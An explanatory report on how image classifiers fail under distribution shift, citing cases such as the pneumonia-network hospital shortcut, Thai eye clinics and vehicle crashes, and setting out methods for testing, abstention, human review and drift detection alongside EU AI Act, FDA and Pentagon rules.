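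A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only about 1% of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but its entire 95% confidence interval, 0.745 to 0.885, is below 0.931.

The researchers suspected a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of all the pneumonia cases in the combined data and 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one therefore has an AUC of about

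½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86,

without using anything about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule. They also trained networks to name the hospital, and these were right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places.

That shows a network could use the hospital as a clue. To test whether the pneumonia network did, the researchers selected training sets in which the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or rates that differed by a factor of ten. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. With unequal rates, its AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Since the researchers had changed only the rates, this is strong evidence that the network had used the difference between hospitals.

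Combining data from several sources is a common remedy for distribution shift, but it helps only if the source doesn't predict the label. Here the source did predict the label, so combining the data created the shortcut. Networks trained on X-rays from just one of the two hospitals did worse at the other, but they did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from their own hospital.

No doctor relied on these research networks, but published systems often perform worse at new hospitals too. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them, and for 21 it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

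*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Google program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina met unfamiliar conditions in Thai clinics. Nurses there often took the photographs in poor lighting. The program did not grade photographs below a set quality, and it rejected 21% of the first 1,838. This was safer than guessing, but some patients had to have their photographs retaken and others had to travel to see a specialist.

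### Viewpoint, setting and who noticed

| Case | What was unfamiliar | Link to distribution shift | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, Phoenix | Orientation relative to direction of travel | Plausible | Two collisions, which Waymo reviewed |
| Overturned truck, Taiwan | Pose of the truck | Unknown | A collision and a video |
| Ford crashes | Speed and darkness, compared with the tests | Shown for the tests, not the training data | NTSB investigation after three deaths |
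| Tesla FSD | Glare and airborne dust or fog | Possible, but information was also missing | Crash reports to NHTSA |
| Waymo on freeways | Construction zones on a new type of road | Plausible for the recognition failures | Waymo's reviews, then the state regulator |
| Air Force test | Viewpoint, sensor and number of targets | Strong, but with three changes at once | Testers who knew the right answers |
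| Project Maven | Weather and visibility | Possible, but information was also missing | Pentagon measurements |
| Pneumonia networks | Hospital | Shown by experiment | Researchers with labelled X-rays from a third source |
| Thai eye clinics | Lighting | Probable | The program's own quality check |

Only the pickup, the overturned truck and the missile test involved an unusual orientation or viewpoint, and none of them shows the effect of that factor alone, as the rendered experiments did. Most of the other cases involved a change of setting, probably because companies and hospitals move systems to new places far more often than those systems encounter overturned vehicles.

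The systems' own warnings rarely revealed the problem. The Thai program is the exception, but it was checking picture quality, which is much easier than checking whether a sharp picture shows something unfamiliar. Elsewhere, people found the problem because something had visibly gone wrong or because they already had the right answers. Sometimes those people were outsiders, such as Austin's school district, which documented 19 violations by Waymos near its buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA is now examining why most of the violations it knows of came after Waymo's fix.

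Even a fatal crash may leave too little data to explain it. The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car stored only the last two seconds before impact, and the car in San Antonio recorded less. Federal rules did not require Ford to record this data.

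## How can a classifier be tested and supervised before and during use?

An organisation can find many of a classifier's weaknesses before they cause harm by testing it under each expected condition and checking samples of its answers during use. Official rules in Europe and the United States call for much of this work but set no general accuracy figure. The main European requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

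### Writing down the operating conditions

Testing starts with a written description of where and how people will use the classifier. In driving, engineers call this the operational design domain, which the standards body SAE International defines as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, such as road types and times of day.

For example, the specification for a roadside camera that has to recognise vehicles after accidents might list five poses (upright, on the left side, on the right side, on the roof, and nose-down in a ditch), four settings (open road, tunnel, junction and construction zone) and three light levels. It should also fix the camera model, the camera's height and the smallest vehicle, in pixels, that the classifier has to recognise.

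A limit on where a system can be used only helps if somebody can tell when the system is outside it. Excluding dense fog does little good if the software can't detect it, which was part of the problem in the Tesla crashes. The organisation should also estimate how often each condition will occur and how serious a mistake would be. An overturned lorry may appear in only one picture in 10,000, but detecting it may be the reason for installing the camera.

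### How many pictures each condition needs

Suppose the classifier gets all of n test pictures right. Its true error rate p could still be above zero, because the chance of making no errors in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A test with no errors on 300 pictures therefore supports a claim of "at most 1% errors". A claim of at most 0.1% would need 3,000 pictures with no errors. If the classifier makes one error, the 1% claim needs about 475 pictures, and with two errors it needs about 630. The organisation has to choose the number of pictures before testing, since adding pictures until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

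The test pictures also have to show the condition being tested. If overturned vehicles appear in one picture in 10,000, a random sample of 50,000 would contain about five, and collecting 300 would take about three million pictures.

Collecting pictures of each condition on purpose takes much less work than waiting for it to turn up by chance. Testers should also report accuracy separately for each condition, since the average hides failures in rare ones. Five poses, four settings and three light levels make 60 combinations, so 300 pictures of each come to 18,000. Even that is too few to show that the error rate is below 1% in all 60. If the true rate were just over 1% everywhere, about three combinations would still show no errors by luck. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1% in every combination, the organisation needs about 700 pictures of each, or 42,000 in total.

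Most of the classifiers described so far would fail such a test badly in unusual conditions, so it makes sense to run a smaller one first. Twenty pictures per combination, or 1,200 in all, will usually distinguish a combination with 50% accuracy from one with 95%. A classifier with 50% accuracy would get at least 16 of the 20 right less than 1% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy would do so more than 99% of the time. The organisation can then fix or exclude the worst combinations before paying for the large test.

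Testers sometimes cover every pair of conditions instead of every combination of three. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to include each pose with each setting and each light level, and each setting with each light level. Testing only pairs can miss failures that occur only when three particular conditions are combined. Abbas and Deny found that the losses from rotation and from small size multiply, so the worst results may well occur when several difficulties are present at once.

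All of these figures assume that the pictures are independent, but 300 frames of one overturned truck are closer to a single trial than to 300. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per object and ρ is the correlation between results on the same object. With ten trucks, 30 pictures of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If the classifier makes no errors on them, the test supports an error rate of at most about 15%.

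### Staged photographs and rendered scenes

Few organisations can stage hundreds of test photographs of lorries overturned in a tunnel. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in unusual poses on request, and testers might be able to do the same with vehicles at a scrapyard or a fire service's training ground. Staged photographs include real lens effects, reflections and dirt, but they may lack the smoke, broken glass and bystanders of a real accident, and they can't show how often each condition occurs.

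Rendering makes it practical to test on 18,000 pictures and lets testers change one thing at a time, but the 3/n bound then applies only to rendered pictures. In Leclerc and colleagues' test, about 15% of results on renders differed from those on photographs, so a perfect score on renders, however many were tested, could not by itself support a claim of a 1% error rate on photographs.

A reasonable plan is to render all 60 combinations, then photograph the ones with poor results and a random selection of the others. The random selection matters because a renderer can also make a condition easier than it is in real photographs, and testers who photographed only the failures would miss this.

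Neither method covers a condition that nobody listed. A tester who included towed vehicles could easily leave out a pickup towed backwards with its front wheels turned. Running the classifier on live pictures without acting on its answers, known as shadow mode, can reveal such cases, though rare ones may still take months to appear.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

In use, the classifier can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the picture to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

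coverage = answers given / all pictures

selective error = wrong answers / answers given.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. How much it helps depends on whether the classifier is less confident about the difficult pictures. The table uses the invented classifier from earlier (95% right on usual poses, 30% on unusual ones) in a field where 30% of pictures show unusual poses. The figures are per 1,000 pictures, and the effects of the threshold are also invented.

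| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective error | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 245 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Threshold, low confidence on most unusual poses | 720 | 57 | 7.9% | 280 |
| Threshold, high confidence on most unusual poses | 915 | 212 | 23.2% | 85 |

In the last row, which resembles the Air Force's missile detector, the threshold achieves almost nothing.

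Even in the better case, a developer who sets the threshold on the original test set will underestimate the error in the field. Only 2% of the test pictures show unusual poses, so the same threshold gives a selective error of about 2.2% on the test set, against 7.9% in the field. The developer should instead set the threshold on labelled local pictures with a realistic share of difficult ones.

Abstaining also causes problems, as the Thai eye clinics found. A moving car leaves no time for a second opinion, and if its software takes no action when a classification is uncertain, the car keeps going, as the Ford did in Philadelphia.

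### What human reviewers can catch

Suppose reviewers are right on 95% of the 280 pictures in the middle row of the table. They make 14 errors, in addition to the 57 the classifier made on pictures that nobody reviewed. Even perfect reviewers would leave those 57 uncorrected. An organisation therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident answers, because a reviewer who saw only low-confidence pictures would never see a hare that the classifier had labelled a deer with a confidence of 0.97.

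Workload also limits human review. If a camera network produces 10,000 pictures a day and the classifier abstains on 28% of them, reviewing those pictures at ten seconds each takes nearly eight hours a day. Reviewers who see the classifier's suggestion first may also accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. One precaution is to hide the suggestion until the reviewer has answered.

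Supervising a system as it acts is harder than approving each action beforehand, because the supervisor has to notice an error and intervene in time. Both drivers in the fatal Ford crashes failed to do this. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

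### Detecting drift

Conditions change gradually after deployment, as plants grow around a wildlife camera or a hospital admits different patients. This is called drift. Software can look for drift in unlabelled pictures by tracking their brightness, the share of predictions in each class, or the average of the network's internal features. These checks are easy to run, but they don't show whether a change is harmful. The first snow of winter may trigger an alarm without affecting accuracy, and the checks may miss a change in which labels are correct.

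Labelling a random sample of pictures measures accuracy directly. If an organisation labels 200 random pictures a week and the classifier normally gets 94% right, chance typically moves the weekly figure by about 1.7 percentage points. An alarm set three times that far below 94%, at about 89%, will rarely go off by mistake. A drop to 75.5%, as in the earlier example, will almost certainly set it off in the first week.

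But if the share of unusual poses only doubles, from 2% to 4%, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. The same kind of alarm would need more than 3,000 labelled pictures a week to have even a 50% chance of detecting this drop. Labelling extra pictures of the risky conditions is more efficient than enlarging the random sample. The alarms then need strict thresholds, because 60 checks a week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 156 false alarms a year.

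Correct labels may arrive late or not at all. A biopsy can take weeks, and an animal in a blurred picture may never be identified with certainty. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance what to do while it waits, such as raise the threshold or go back to manual work.

### New cameras, new sites and new versions

A new sensor or site can change the pictures as much as years of drift, so the old test results may no longer apply. The most efficient way to test a new camera is to photograph the same scenes with both cameras. If the classifier is right only with the old camera in 30 of 500 scenes and only with the new one in 5, accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. With a separate set of 500 scenes for each camera and accuracy near 90%, the standard error would be about 1.9 points.

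A new site needs its own labelled sample, because nobody can photograph the same patients or animals in both places. Reweighting the old results is enough only if the frequency of each condition is all that has changed, and the organisation has to check that first.

Testers need to repeat all the tests after a classifier is retrained, including those for conditions where the old version did well. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change how a network handles unusual pictures. Testers also need some fresh pictures each time, because once developers have used a set of failures to improve the classifier, a good score on that set is weak evidence of how it will do on other pictures.

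### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and suppliers have to state accuracy figures in the instructions. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or sample size.

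These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

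These rules generally do not cover a system that reaches the market before the date that applies to it, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppliers can keep selling the same type and model. Moving an unchanged classifier to a new hospital apparently would not count as a design change, even though it can lower accuracy just as much.

The Act also leaves cars to separate vehicle-safety laws, which will have to include similar requirements. The 2026 amendment treats machinery in much the same way. For medical devices and some other products, the European Commission can limit parts of Articles 10 and 15 where existing product law protects people equally well. The Act does not cover military systems.

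Suppliers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The European Union dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these plans, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary one.

### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, and a significant change to the software can require a new review. Since the end of 2022, the law has let manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance of December 2024 describes the three parts of such a plan:

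- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For example, a plan could cover extending a program to pictures from a new scanner and set the accuracy that the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Agreeing on the revalidation test before anyone knows the result makes it harder to choose a convenient test later.

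In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended reporting performance for relevant subgroups and described plans for monitoring devices in use. FDA guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can meet legal requirements in another way.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for nearly all the steps above. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. At the second review, they check that testers used realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that a monitoring regime can detect changes in the environment, the data inputs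 and how people use the weapon.

A new version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive also requires a form of abstention, in which a weapon stops or requests the operator's input if it can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels", but it sets no maximum error rate. Under the directive, reducing this risk doesn't mean never engaging targets. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator need testing but not the senior review. A program that only points out possible targets to an analyst, as the Air Force's missile detector might have done, would therefore probably not need the review either. The deputy secretary of defense can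 waive the review in urgent cases.

These details come from the January 2023 text, which may change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which a test confined to those conditions cannot show. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement.

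Wood and Hamilton point out that a model in the field benefits from retraining on recent local data, but testing one version can take longer than producing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review models during development. This could reveal problems sooner, but each retrained version would still need testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing during development, and the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled systems under operational conditions.

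Practice may lag behind these documents. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report show* (2026), three of the ten officials the GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were in early stages, and ten is too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. But the unit that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.
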